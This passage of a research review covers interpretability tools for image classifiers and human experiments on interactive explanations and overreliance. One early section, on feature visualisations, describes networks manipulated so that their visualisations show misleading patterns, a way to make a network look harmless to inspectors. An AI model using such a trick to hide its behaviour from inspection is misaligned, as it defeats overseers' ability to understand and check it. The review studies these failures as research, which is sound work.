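The low-activation images helped most, raising accuracy by about 6 or 7 percentage points on birds and cars. Reconstructions added only 1 or 2 more points and slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Most of the tools described so far show only the images that activate a neuron most, so adding some low-activation images would be an easy improvement.

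Reconstructions can also show a change that doesn't correspond to the one the user asked for. When Gu and colleagues steered individual patch features, the feature they were monitoring changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The benchmark also left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on grass or water would want to know about those features.

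### Pictures generated to activate a neuron

The pictures of neurons in Microscope are feature visualisations. To make one, a program repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the neuron's activation. The result may look nothing like a photo, so it may not show anything about how the network processes photos.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that feature visualisations can misrepresent a network, using networks built so that their visualisations displayed arbitrary patterns unrelated to what the neurons did with ordinary images. This is possible because a network can process the generated pictures through one set of connections and photos through another. Someone who wanted to hide what a network does could use this method to make it look harmless.

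The researchers also found that networks nobody has tampered with, which are probably the kind most users study, process feature visualisations very differently from photos. The problem is therefore not limited to deliberate deception, although this doesn't mean that every such picture is wrong.

Another response is to make the pictures more like real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photos. For neurons inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that matter for the chosen neuron. Otherwise a picture for a beak neuron might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

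ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO, a leading earlier method. Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people. Participants rated VITAL's pictures 4 or 5 out of 5 far more often than other methods' pictures, both for matching a class name and for matching photos that activate a neuron. In the hardest task, participants described pictures without being told the class, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were much closer in meaning to the correct class name than their descriptions of the other methods' pictures. VITAL also did best in a separate test where participants chose between options.

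These results show that people can recognise what the pictures depict. They are weaker evidence about what the network relies on, because VITAL uses photos of a class as a reference when generating that class's picture. If a network recognised zebras from a small patch of stripes, VITAL might still generate a picture of most of a zebra.

The pictures are more useful for forming guesses to test on photos. For example, VITAL's pictures suggested that ResNet50's pineapple class uses neurons that detect collections of fruit. A user could check this by comparing the network's pineapple score for a single pineapple with its score for a bowl of other fruit.

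### Beyond the strongest activations

A label can fit all of a neuron's top images and still be wrong. For example, a neuron might respond to every breed of dog, but most strongly to poodles, so that its top images show only poodles. The label "poodle" would fit those images but miss the other breeds. "Animal" would also fit, but most animals don't activate the neuron. Earlier crowdsourced studies usually asked people whether a label matched the top images, which would not reveal either mistake.

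*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across ImageNet's whole validation set. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper but usually misses rare concepts. If one image in a thousand shows a concept, about 90% of random samples of 100 images won't contain it.

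They therefore showed people more of the images likely to affect the result, such as those that activate the neuron strongly and probably contain the concept. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimated which images contained it. The formula then corrects for the uneven selection:

ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] aᵢcᵢ

Here n is the number of images checked, aᵢ is the neuron's activation for image xᵢ, and cᵢ records whether people found the concept in it. Both aᵢ and cᵢ are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. p is the chance of picking the image in a random sample, and q is the chance of picking it with this method. If q is ten times p, the image counts a tenth as much. The method reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

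Human error was another problem, since the online workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If only one image in 1,000 shows a concept, a worker with this error rate would wrongly mark about 130 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the workers' answers with an estimate of how likely the concept was beforehand. If that probability is 1% and two workers both mark the image, the probability that the concept is really there is

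(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

If SigLIP's initial estimate had been 50%, the same two answers would have raised the probability to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates this way cut the cost by another factor of about five. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of testing 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

The study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two models. The first two results columns use a starting probability of 1% for every image. The last column also includes the results that used SigLIP's estimates.

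| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations came first for both models. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. It may also have had an advantage because it chose its labels with SigLIP, which the evaluation also used. Without SigLIP's starting probabilities, the method's lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 was small enough to be due to chance.

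MAIA's descriptions had helped people pick out the images that activated a neuron strongly, but they may have been too specific to cover weaker activations, which could explain its poor result here. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that methods based on language models were less consistent, describing some neurons very accurately and others poorly.

All the correlations were low, partly because workers made mistakes and partly because one short label can't describe a neuron that responds to several things. Linear Explanations can combine concepts, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In an automatic test on the vision transformer, combining an average of 1.8 concepts per neuron raised the method's score from 0.30 to 0.35.

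This kind of test measures how well a label describes what activates a neuron across a whole dataset, but not whether the neuron affects the model's predictions. The workers also weren't specialists, so they would be poorly suited to checking labels such as "calcification" on mammograms.

### Verifying labels before users see them

Some methods test each label before displaying it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced one called SIEVE in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. It first discards neurons that don't respond much more strongly to some images than to others. For each remaining neuron, it groups the images that activate it most and proposes labels for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures from each label, and SIEVE counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original dataset.

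One neuron in ResNet-18 had two proposed labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both based on the images that activated it most. Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% of those of curly coats. A user looking only at the top images could easily have chosen the wrong label.

On ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels averaged 86.3%, against 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, but SIEVE discards labels with below-average scores and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step it scored 72.9%, which is probably a fairer comparison, though that figure still excludes neurons without a clear preference. Discarding bad labels is useful in a tool, but users should be able to see how many neurons this leaves without a label.

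A high score shows that the label can produce pictures that activate the neuron, but other pictures may activate it too, and the score doesn't identify which part of a picture is responsible. For example, a generated picture of a curly coat usually also shows a dog, and the neuron may be responding to either. The method also depends on how well the generator can produce the relevant kind of image. For a network trained on satellite images, the average fell to 75.5%, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views.

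People can also check the labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for finding bad labels among 16,384 learned features of a language model. For each feature, it shows experts three automatically written explanations, several quality scores and examples of text that activate the feature. The experts classify some of the features by hand, and a program uses their decisions to classify the rest. DECODE hasn't been tested on image features, but image tools also have too many features for anyone to check individually.

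Some errors appeared only when experts compared two features. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The explanation for the "state" feature was accurate, but the split between the two features was arbitrary. If an image model split red birds between two features in this way, switching off one feature would be as misleading as switching off one of many neurons that share a concept.

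Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, using a score that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. Automatic quality scores alone reached 0.36, individual experts with the program's help reached 0.37 to 0.41, and all three experts' work combined reached 0.62. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, much better than the program's 0.23 to 0.29. One of the researchers had made the final decisions for the reference set with help from a language model, so the scores measure agreement with that person's judgment rather than with a known truth.

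The order in which experts saw the evidence also seemed to matter. One expert read the points on which the automatic explanations agreed before looking at the examples, and later reversed three decisions. The two who looked at the examples first didn't have this problem. Three people are too few to establish the effect, but a tool could easily show examples before its suggested label. Another expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would activate. Interactive image tools let users edit a photo for the same reason.

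### Steering needs random controls

Steering shows what happens when someone changes a component, but other components might have the same effect. Stevens and colleagues, for example, did not change unrelated features as a control in their blue jay experiment.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ran this kind of control on attention heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Earlier researchers had looked for heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. In one earlier study, forcing such heads to attend to a chosen panel of a comic strip made the model's answer follow that panel 83.1% of the time. A tool could use this intervention to let people direct the model's attention by clicking on a region. The result could also be read as evidence that these particular heads control which part of the image the model uses.

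Kadir and Sonntag found heads in 12 ways, varying the type of question, the images and the words from which they measured attention. Each time they selected the 100 heads with the most attention to the relevant region. They then showed the model four photos in a grid, with a multiple-choice question about one of them, and steered the selected heads towards one photo. The steering was strong enough to send practically all of those heads' attention there. Their contrast score is

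CERS = P(correct | steer to the correct photo) − P(correct | steer to a wrong photo)

averaged over all the questions. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the score for that question is 0.3. Because both cases use the same heads, image and question, side effects that don't depend on the direction of steering cancel out.

The control experiment used randomly chosen heads from the same layers. None of the 12 selected sets steered the model significantly better than its random counterparts. For example, one set scored 0.148, while 20 random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets varied from −0.34 to 0.84. Comparing a selected set with a single random one, as two earlier studies did, therefore provides little evidence, because the selected heads can look impressive or useless depending on which random set is used.

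Steering can change the answer, but a successful change isn't evidence that the selected heads normally do this job. Forcing 100 heads to attend to one photo is a drastic intervention, and many different sets of heads can probably carry enough information to affect the answer. A small trial suggested that some of the selected sets may do better than random ones when the steering is weaker.

Kadir and Sonntag also tried the opposite experiment, preventing the selected heads from attending to the image at all. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer, and subtracted the drop when the model was given an unrelated image. The two most important sets of heads scored 0.116 and 0.126, while the 250 random sets compared with each averaged almost exactly zero. Researchers had found both sets by measuring attention from the words of a question such as "Find the truck."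 Sets found from the last word of the prompt had no clear effect on this model, even though they attended to the image just as much.

The model therefore depends on some heads more than others, even though steering them is no more effective than steering random ones. A tool that offers steering could also steer, say, 20 random sets of heads and show how the user's choice ranks among them. This would take many more runs of the model, so it might have to be an optional check rather than run after every click.

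## Experiments on decision accuracy

An explanation tool may pass every test of faithfulness and still not help people decide whether to accept the model's answer. Researchers test whether it helps by asking people to make decisions that have a known right answer. The most informative experiments give one group an explanation they can change and another group the same explanation in fixed form. If the second group gets no explanation, any difference in accuracy could come from the extra information rather than the interaction.

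### Earlier experiments on text and tables

Researchers had reasons to expect interaction to help. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Kulesza and colleagues in which interactivity improved people's understanding of a system and their ability to correct its mistakes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Mysore and colleagues in which a text document recommender's accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when users edited the concepts behind its recommendations. Users of such a system presumably know what they want to read, so their edits add information it lacked, but someone who tells a classifier to look at a bird's beak may have no information about the species that the classifier lacks.

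In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested people's decisions on three tasks. In two of them, participants read a short table about a defendant and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend (in one task) or break the terms of release before trial (in the other). In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The static explanation showed the model's prediction and coloured the details or words that most influenced it. The interactive version also let participants change the defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from the biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

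Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,296 participants per task to six groups. Some groups had the model's help only while practising, some also had it during the 20 test cases, and one had none. Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any task, and they did not reduce overreliance. With 216 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting even a small effect. People did classify biographies more accurately when they had the model's help during the test, whether the explanation was static or interactive.

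Participants with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, and in the two criminal-justice tasks they were more likely to call the help useful. In one of these tasks, they named age and type of offence more often as important to their decisions, and prior convictions less often. In the other, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suspect that interaction reinforced existing biases. For example, people who already think age matters might move the age slider, see the prediction change and feel that they were right. But this analysis was exploratory, and race was one of the best predictors in the second dataset, so naming it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

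A pilot study with 15 people suggests another reason for the disappointing result. Some participants barely touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Users can explore many questions about a prediction with a slider, but they have to think of one that would expose a mistake.

### Choosing where a bird classifier looks

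Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with images, using CHM-Corr, the bird classifier that mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager. The classifier compares patches of a new photo with those of the 50 most similar training photos. The static version shows users the predicted species and the best-matching patches in five photos of that species. In the interactive version, CHM-Corr++, users can also choose which patches the classifier compares, as many times as they like.

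Participants had to accept or reject the classifier's original label. For the cardinal, the right decision was to reject "Summer Tanager", whatever labels appeared later. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) had used the same kind of yes-or-no question to test static explanations. Nguyen and colleagues chose 600 photos. The classifier had labelled half of them wrongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

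The 18 participants were machine learning experts, mostly master's and doctoral students. They worked in batches of 20 photos and made 1,400 decisions, 560 with static explanations and 840 with interactive ones. The table shows how often they were right.

| Photos | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Classifier right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Classifier wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

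Participants accepted about 40% of the wrong labels with either version, so interaction did not visibly reduce overreliance. The overall difference of 0.89 percentage points was not statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, though. Accuracy varied between batches with a standard deviation of 12.36 points for the 28 static batches and 10.42 for the 42 interactive ones. If the batches were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

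√(12.36²/28 + 10.42²/42) ≈ 2.84

A rough 95% interval runs from about 5 points worse to 6 points better (0.89 ± 1.96 × 2.84). For photos the classifier got wrong, the same calculation gives about 9 points worse to 8 points better.

The 70 batches were not independent, because eighteen people completed about four each and someone who is good at judging birds will tend to do well every time. The real uncertainty is probably larger. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report randomly assigning participants to the two versions. Their title says that interaction does "not always" improve accuracy, which is about as much as the data can support.

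The even mix of right and wrong labels also matters for practical use. Suppose a classifier labeled 80% of photos correctly and people accepted and rejected labels at the rates in the table. Their decisions would be correct about 80% of the time with static explanations and 81% with interactive ones, but accepting every label would also give 80%. People can improve accuracy more if they see mainly the difficult cases. The 2022 study tried this by having the system accept its most confident labels automatically and leave the rest to people.

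### When a wrong label doesn't change

Participants using CHM-Corr++ tried a new selection of patches 1.93 times per photo on average, so they saw about three predictions for each photo. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the participants' decisions by whether and how the predicted label changed.

| Original label | After the user chose patches | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
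| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43% |

When a user selects the head and then the wing, both tests use the same classifier and the same 50 training photos. If the wrong species dominates those photos, many selections will lead to it, and the user may feel that several tests have confirmed it. When a wrong label stayed the same across selections, participants accepted it 47% of the time, so they did little better than guessing.

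A changed label seems to have made people more doubtful even when the original was correct. They rejected 25% of correct original labels that changed, compared with 9% of those that stayed the same. This offset some of the benefit of being more suspicious of wrong labels.

By a rough estimate from the averages, labels changed about a quarter of the time when the original label was right and between half and three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A change was therefore an imperfect warning of an error. Someone who rejected every label that changed and accepted every label that didn't would have been right about 64% to 73% of the time, no better than the participants were.

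These comparisons are correlational because the researchers didn't control which labels changed. A photo of an unusual or ambiguous bird may make both the classifier and the user less certain. To measure the effect of the change itself, researchers could show some users the result of a selection and hide it from others.

When a selection produced the right species, participants still accepted the original wrong label 35% of the time. Machine learning experts don't necessarily know birds, so experienced birders might benefit more.

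Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the overall result. One is that the birds were mostly centred and easy to see, so the classifier was already using suitable patches. Choosing patches might help more in cluttered scenes. The other is that the classifier has weaknesses that choosing patches can't fix. For example, if the 50 similar photos don't include the right species, the classifier can't predict it. For one photo of a chipping sparrow, new selections changed the label from Baird's sparrow to clay-coloured, vesper and finally savannah sparrow, all of them wrong.

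Both explanations are plausible, but they suggest different improvements. Researchers could test the first by repeating the experiment with cluttered photos, and the second by using only photos for which at least one selection gives the right answer.

### Correcting named concepts

Choosing patches leaves the user to work out what the classifier detects in them. A concept bottleneck model labels the concepts it detects, so a user can correct a specific mistake. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people that tested whether this improves decisions.

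In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photos of sparrows as one of two similar species, Le Conte's or Savannah. The model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. It scored each concept between −1 and 1, multiplied the scores by fixed weights and added them up to choose a label.

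Users saw each concept as a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if it hadn't. Those with editable concepts could click on a box to reverse it, which set the score to 1 or −1 and updated the label. If the model had missed a striped chest, for example, one click could change its answer to Savannah sparrow. Users could not choose a score in between to show that a chest was only slightly striped.

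Each person classified ten items, of which the model labelled eight correctly and two wrongly, and got no feedback on their answers. There were four groups in each experiment, with the following accuracy:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The last two rows directly test interaction, and neither difference was close to significant. By a rough estimate from the reported odds ratios, editable concepts could have lowered accuracy on emails by up to about 6 points or raised it by up to about 3, compared with fixed ones. For sparrows, the range is about 6 points in either direction. A large benefit is unlikely in these tasks, but a small one is possible.

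The sparrow results also suggest that a model's help can mislead. On photos the model labelled correctly, people without help were right 74% of the time, and those with editable concepts 89%. On photos it labelled wrongly, people without help tended to do best, those with editable concepts were right 60% of the time, and those with fixed concepts scored somewhat lower. None of these differences was significant, and with only two such photos per person, the gap between fixed and editable concepts could easily be due to chance.

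Seeing fixed concepts helped people when the model mislabeled emails. Those who saw only the wrong label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts. People can apparently notice a wrong label from a suspicious list of concepts, even when they can't edit anything.

In the sparrow experiment, 130 people were excluded for failing attention checks in the group without help from the model, compared with 19 in the group with fixed concepts and 9 in the group with editable ones. This mainly affects comparisons with the group that had no help, because the people who remained in it may have been unusually attentive. Bogani and colleagues also assigned only the first 400 participants at random, then placed another 151 in particular groups to fill them. The results were the same when they used only the first 400.

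### Using a control and being right

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models, "and particularly their interactive component", can improve decisions. The claim about interaction depends on how accurate people were when they used the controls. In the sparrow experiment, participants with editable concepts were right on 88% of the photos for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. With emails, participants were right on 82% of those for which they changed at least one concept and 83% of the others.

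Participants were more likely to change concepts the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the sparrow experiment, they chang 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email experiment, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%, respectively. But 35% of those who could edit concepts in the sparrow experiment and 36% in the email experiment never did so.

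When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never clicked, accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly better than seeing only the label (p = 0.049), but still not significantly better than seeing fixed concepts. The exclusion also makes the comparison unfair, because it removes less engaged people from only one group. About a third of the people shown fixed concepts might never have clicked either if given the option, but they can't be identified, so they remain in their group's average. This can make the group that could click look better even if clicking has no effect.

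Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because excluding the same kind of participants made no such difference in the email task. This is weak evidence, because the extra care that makes someone click may matter more when telling two sparrows apart than when reading an email.

The comparison between photos has a similar weakness. The analysis accounts for differences in people's ability and photos' difficulty, but not for how carefully a person looked at a particular photo. A careful look could lead someone both to notice that the model had missed a striped chest and to identify the bird. The instructions also asked people to correct the concepts even if they agreed with the label. Some may have identified the bird before correcting the concepts, in which case the corrections didn't help them identify it.

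Editing concepts may have had a different benefit in the sparrow data. When the model's label was right but some of its concepts were wrong, people with fixed concepts seemed less inclined to accept the label. People who could edit the concepts did not seem to have this problem, perhaps because they could correct an error and see that the label stayed the same. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but the analysis was exploratory and no photo had more than two concept errors.

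Bogani and colleagues suggest that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when users find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and use the controls. The first two conditions come from comparing a task involving emails with one involving sparrows, and the tasks differ in many other ways. An experiment could test the third condition more directly by requiring a random half of participants to check and correct the concepts before deciding.

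### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues studied concept corrections by doctors, who should be better than online volunteers at spotting a model's mistakes. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photos as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these photos correctly. It displayed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider that changed the concept's value and updated the model's label. One of the two groups of participants also saw heatmaps.

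Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes on 32 of the 120 photos. About half of these were simple corrections, in which a doctor moved a concept's slider once, to nearly 0 or 1. The rest seem to have been experiments, such as trying intermediate values or moving the same slider several times. Doctors with heatmaps made only 11 changes, all experimental.

Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. All of them had access to the sliders, so the study can't show how the same doctors would have done with fixed concepts. Twelve people are also far too few to detect a modest difference.

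On the 88 photos where nobody moved a slider, the doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time, more often than the model was right. On the other 32, they agreed with its original label 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But doctors may have used the sliders because they already doubted the label, in which case that doubt, rather than the sliders, would explain the lower agreement.

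The doctors' changes generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's labels. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered a label. In the original research on concept bottleneck models, replacing wrong concepts with their true values improved accuracy, but a computer made the replacements. Doctors choose only a few concepts to correct, and these may have little weight in the model's calculation. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts.

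In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that processed pictures of the cards. Furby and colleagues counted a move as right if it matched a standard strategy guide, whether or not the player won. Four of the eight groups had a model that was about 99% accurate in testing, and the other four had one that was about 81% accurate. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw concepts such as the total value of the hand, one could change the concepts with sliders, and one had sliders and heatmaps.

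Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and they made about two-thirds of their changes with the less accurate model. In the group with sliders but no heatmaps, people who used the sliders were right 84.3% of the time with that model, and those who didn't were right 75.7% of the time. Much of this gap could be due to which people chose to use the sliders, because people who saw the same concepts without sliders were right 81.4% of the time.

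With the accurate model, people who saw concepts without sliders were right 91.0% of the time. The group given sliders did worse, averaging 83.8% among people who used them and 86.6% among those who didn't. With about 13 people per group, this difference could well be chance, and Furby and colleagues don't describe the assignment as random. Across all the groups, they found no significant improvement from using sliders. Their text mentions a trend towards higher accuracy among slider users, but their table shows users averaging slightly less than non-users, 83.3% against 84.7%.

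Furby and colleagues also warn that the sliders led some players to trust the model too much. Players agreed with the model's suggestion on 87% of the 60 moves where they used sliders, compared with 77% of other moves. But the 87% includes agreement with any suggestion the model made while the player was moving the sliders, so each new suggestion gave another chance to agree. Players agreed with the model's first suggestion on 46 of the 60 moves and with its last on 50, and this difference of four moves is weak evidence of greater trust.

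### Overreliance with dashboards and chat

The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. The model's predictions were correct for 70% of the applicants.

One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the importance of each detail and a form for changing the application to get a new prediction. Three more groups got these explanations through a chat. In the basic version, users asked questions by pressing buttons. A second version also reminded them of the reasons for their own first decision, and a third used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to answer questions in free text. The last column of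 the table shows how often people kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Agreed with model | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chat with reminders | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

All four interactive explanations significantly increased agreement with the model, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. People accepted more of the model's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, people with the button-based chat switched to the model's answer 60% of the time, compared with 35% for people without explanations. But they also switched from right answers to wrong ones on other loans.

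The figures for keeping a right answer are less precise than they look, because the model was wrong about only three of the ten loans, but the gap between 57% and 11% is very large. The GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group, so easier conversation seems to have made the problem worse. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as an unplanned follow-up, which makes this comparison somewhat weaker.

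None of the groups had a static explanation, so we can't tell how much of the overreliance came from interaction. Fixed versions of the same charts might have been just as persuasive. The larger experiment by Liu and colleagues compared static and interactive explanations and found similar overreliance with both.

He and colleagues think the cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. After asking several questions and getting sensible answers, a user may feel they have checked the prediction. But most of the answers describe how the model reached the prediction, and a wrong prediction can have a clear explanation. He and colleagues did not test this directly. They had hoped that reminding people of their own reasons would make them more critical, but participants who got the reminders kept their right answers about as rarely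 as those who used the basic chat.

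## Experiments on understanding and checking a model

In the loan and bird experiments, people judged one case at a time. A developer deciding whether to release a model has broader questions, such as when it will fail and whether its explanations are any good. Experiments on these questions measure how well people predict the model's answers or how many faults they find. Some tests of feature labels also asked people for predictions, but of a single feature's activation rather than a whole model's answers.

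### Finding faults in thousands of explanations

A vision-language model can justify its answer in fluent text that describes things the picture doesn't show. Reading every explanation takes too long, so developers usually rely on automatic scores and check a sample by hand. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting both the explanations and the scores, and tries it on multiple-choice questions about images answered by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

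The tool gives each explanation three scores between 0 and 1:

- Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. A language model turns the claims into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the image.
- Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the other options. A program first masks the answer words in the explanation. Another model then estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each option, and the score is the chosen answer's probability divided by the sum for all options.
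- Concept Attribution is the share of the visual concepts relevant to the question that the explanation mentions.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, introduced the first two scores, and Hossain and colleagues added the third.

The scores can disagree sharply. On a question about the relationship between a cow and a sheep, the model chose "symbiotic" when the right answer was "competitive". Its explanation mentioned both animals, so Concept Attribution was a perfect 1. The masked text implied "competitive" with a probability of 0.995 and "symbiotic" with 0.915. The other options added almost nothing, so Contrastiveness was about 0.915/(0.995 + 0.915), or 0.48. Visual Fidelity was only 0.33, partly because nobody can confirm how two animals relate from a single photo.

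None of the three scores measures faithfulness. Qwen produces its answer before its explanation, so an explanation can match the image and support the answer without describing how the model reached it.

ExCritique's main display is a map with one dot per question. Questions appear close together if their images contain similar concepts, and the user can colour the dots by any of the scores. Three charts above the map show how each score is distributed across the dataset. Selecting a range on one chart limits the map to examples in that range. The user can also show only wrong answers, search for a concept or choose a preset filter, such as one for explanations that mention many relevant concepts but make unsupported claims.

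Clicking a dot opens panels with the image, question, answer and explanation. They also show the evidence for each score: which concepts the explanation covered, how the second model answered each yes-or-no question, and how strongly the text supported each option.

In one example, a user displays only the model's wrong answers and narrows them to 11 by selecting low to medium Concept Attribution, medium Visual Fidelity and high Contrastiveness. One of these was to a question about which of two solutions has the higher concentration of green particles. The model answered that the concentrations were equal, but Solution A has more particles in the same volume. The explanation scored 1.00 on Contrastiveness because it clearly supported the wrong answer.

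### Did the linked displays help?

Hossain and colleagues compared ExCritique with a spreadsheet-style interface. Sixteen people with machine learning experience, mostly PhD students, spent ten minutes with each, looking for bad explanations and questionable scores. They used a different dataset each time, and the researchers varied the order. The spreadsheet contained the same kinds of information, including the overall score distributions. Users could sort it and open individual examples, but couldn't filter by range or move between linked displays.

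| Measure | Spreadsheet | ExCritique |
|---|---|---|
| Examples opened | 5.56 | 6.25 |
| Examples flagged as possible problems | 1.69 | 2.44 |
| Self-rated understanding of explanation quality (median, out of 7) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Self-rated understanding of how well the scores work (median, out of 7) | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 72.5 | 69.7 |

The difference in flagged examples was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.04 to 1.47 extra examples. The number of examples opened did not clearly differ between the interfaces. Because both interfaces contained much the same information, the difference in flagged examples is fairly direct evidence that interaction had an effect, although the map's grouping of similar images may count as extra information.

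It is less clear whether people found more real faults, because nobody checked whether the flagged explanations and scores were wrong. Filters lead users to examples with odd combinations of scores, which may look suspicious even when nothing is wrong. By a rough calculation from the averages, participants flagged 39% of the examples they opened with ExCritique and 30% with the spreadsheet. Researchers could settle this by planting known errors in the dataset and counting the errors participants find and the false alarms they raise.

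Participants felt they understood the explanations and scores better with ExCritique, but this result needs some caution because Hossain and colleagues tested five ratings without correcting for the number of comparisons. Ratings of efficiency, transparency and trust did not clearly differ. The researchers expect ExCritique's advantage to grow with practice. This is plausible because several users needed time to learn it, but a ten-minute task is too short to test it.

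Five participants noticed a plausible weakness in the Contrastiveness score. Masking the answer words sometimes left little evidence for it to measure. For example, the model called a black shirt white, and its explanation scored 0.001. That explanation was bad, but a good explanation of why the shirt was black might also have scored poorly once the program had masked the colour words. A developer who discarded explanations with low scores would miss this problem.

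### Judging an answer without seeing the picture

He and colleagues designed their scores for people who can't check the image themselves, such as blind users asking about a photo they have taken. In one example, a model answered that a photo showed noon, citing shadows and a clock on a building, but the correct answer was afternoon. The explanation sounds convincing but doesn't give the time on the clock.

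In the experiment, online participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, without seeing the image. They then marked the answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The experiment used 100 questions from each of two datasets, and each version had 30 participants per dataset. Some participants saw the explanation with no score, while others also saw Visual Fidelity, Contrastiveness, both scores or the product of the two. Another group saw a random number presented as a confidence score.

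The product of the two scores worked best. On one dataset, it raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone and reduced the rate at which people believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. It also made them slightly less likely to reject correct answers. Each score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about 2 to 4 points. Multiplying the scores probably helps because a low score on either one pulls down the result. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6 but a product of 0.27.

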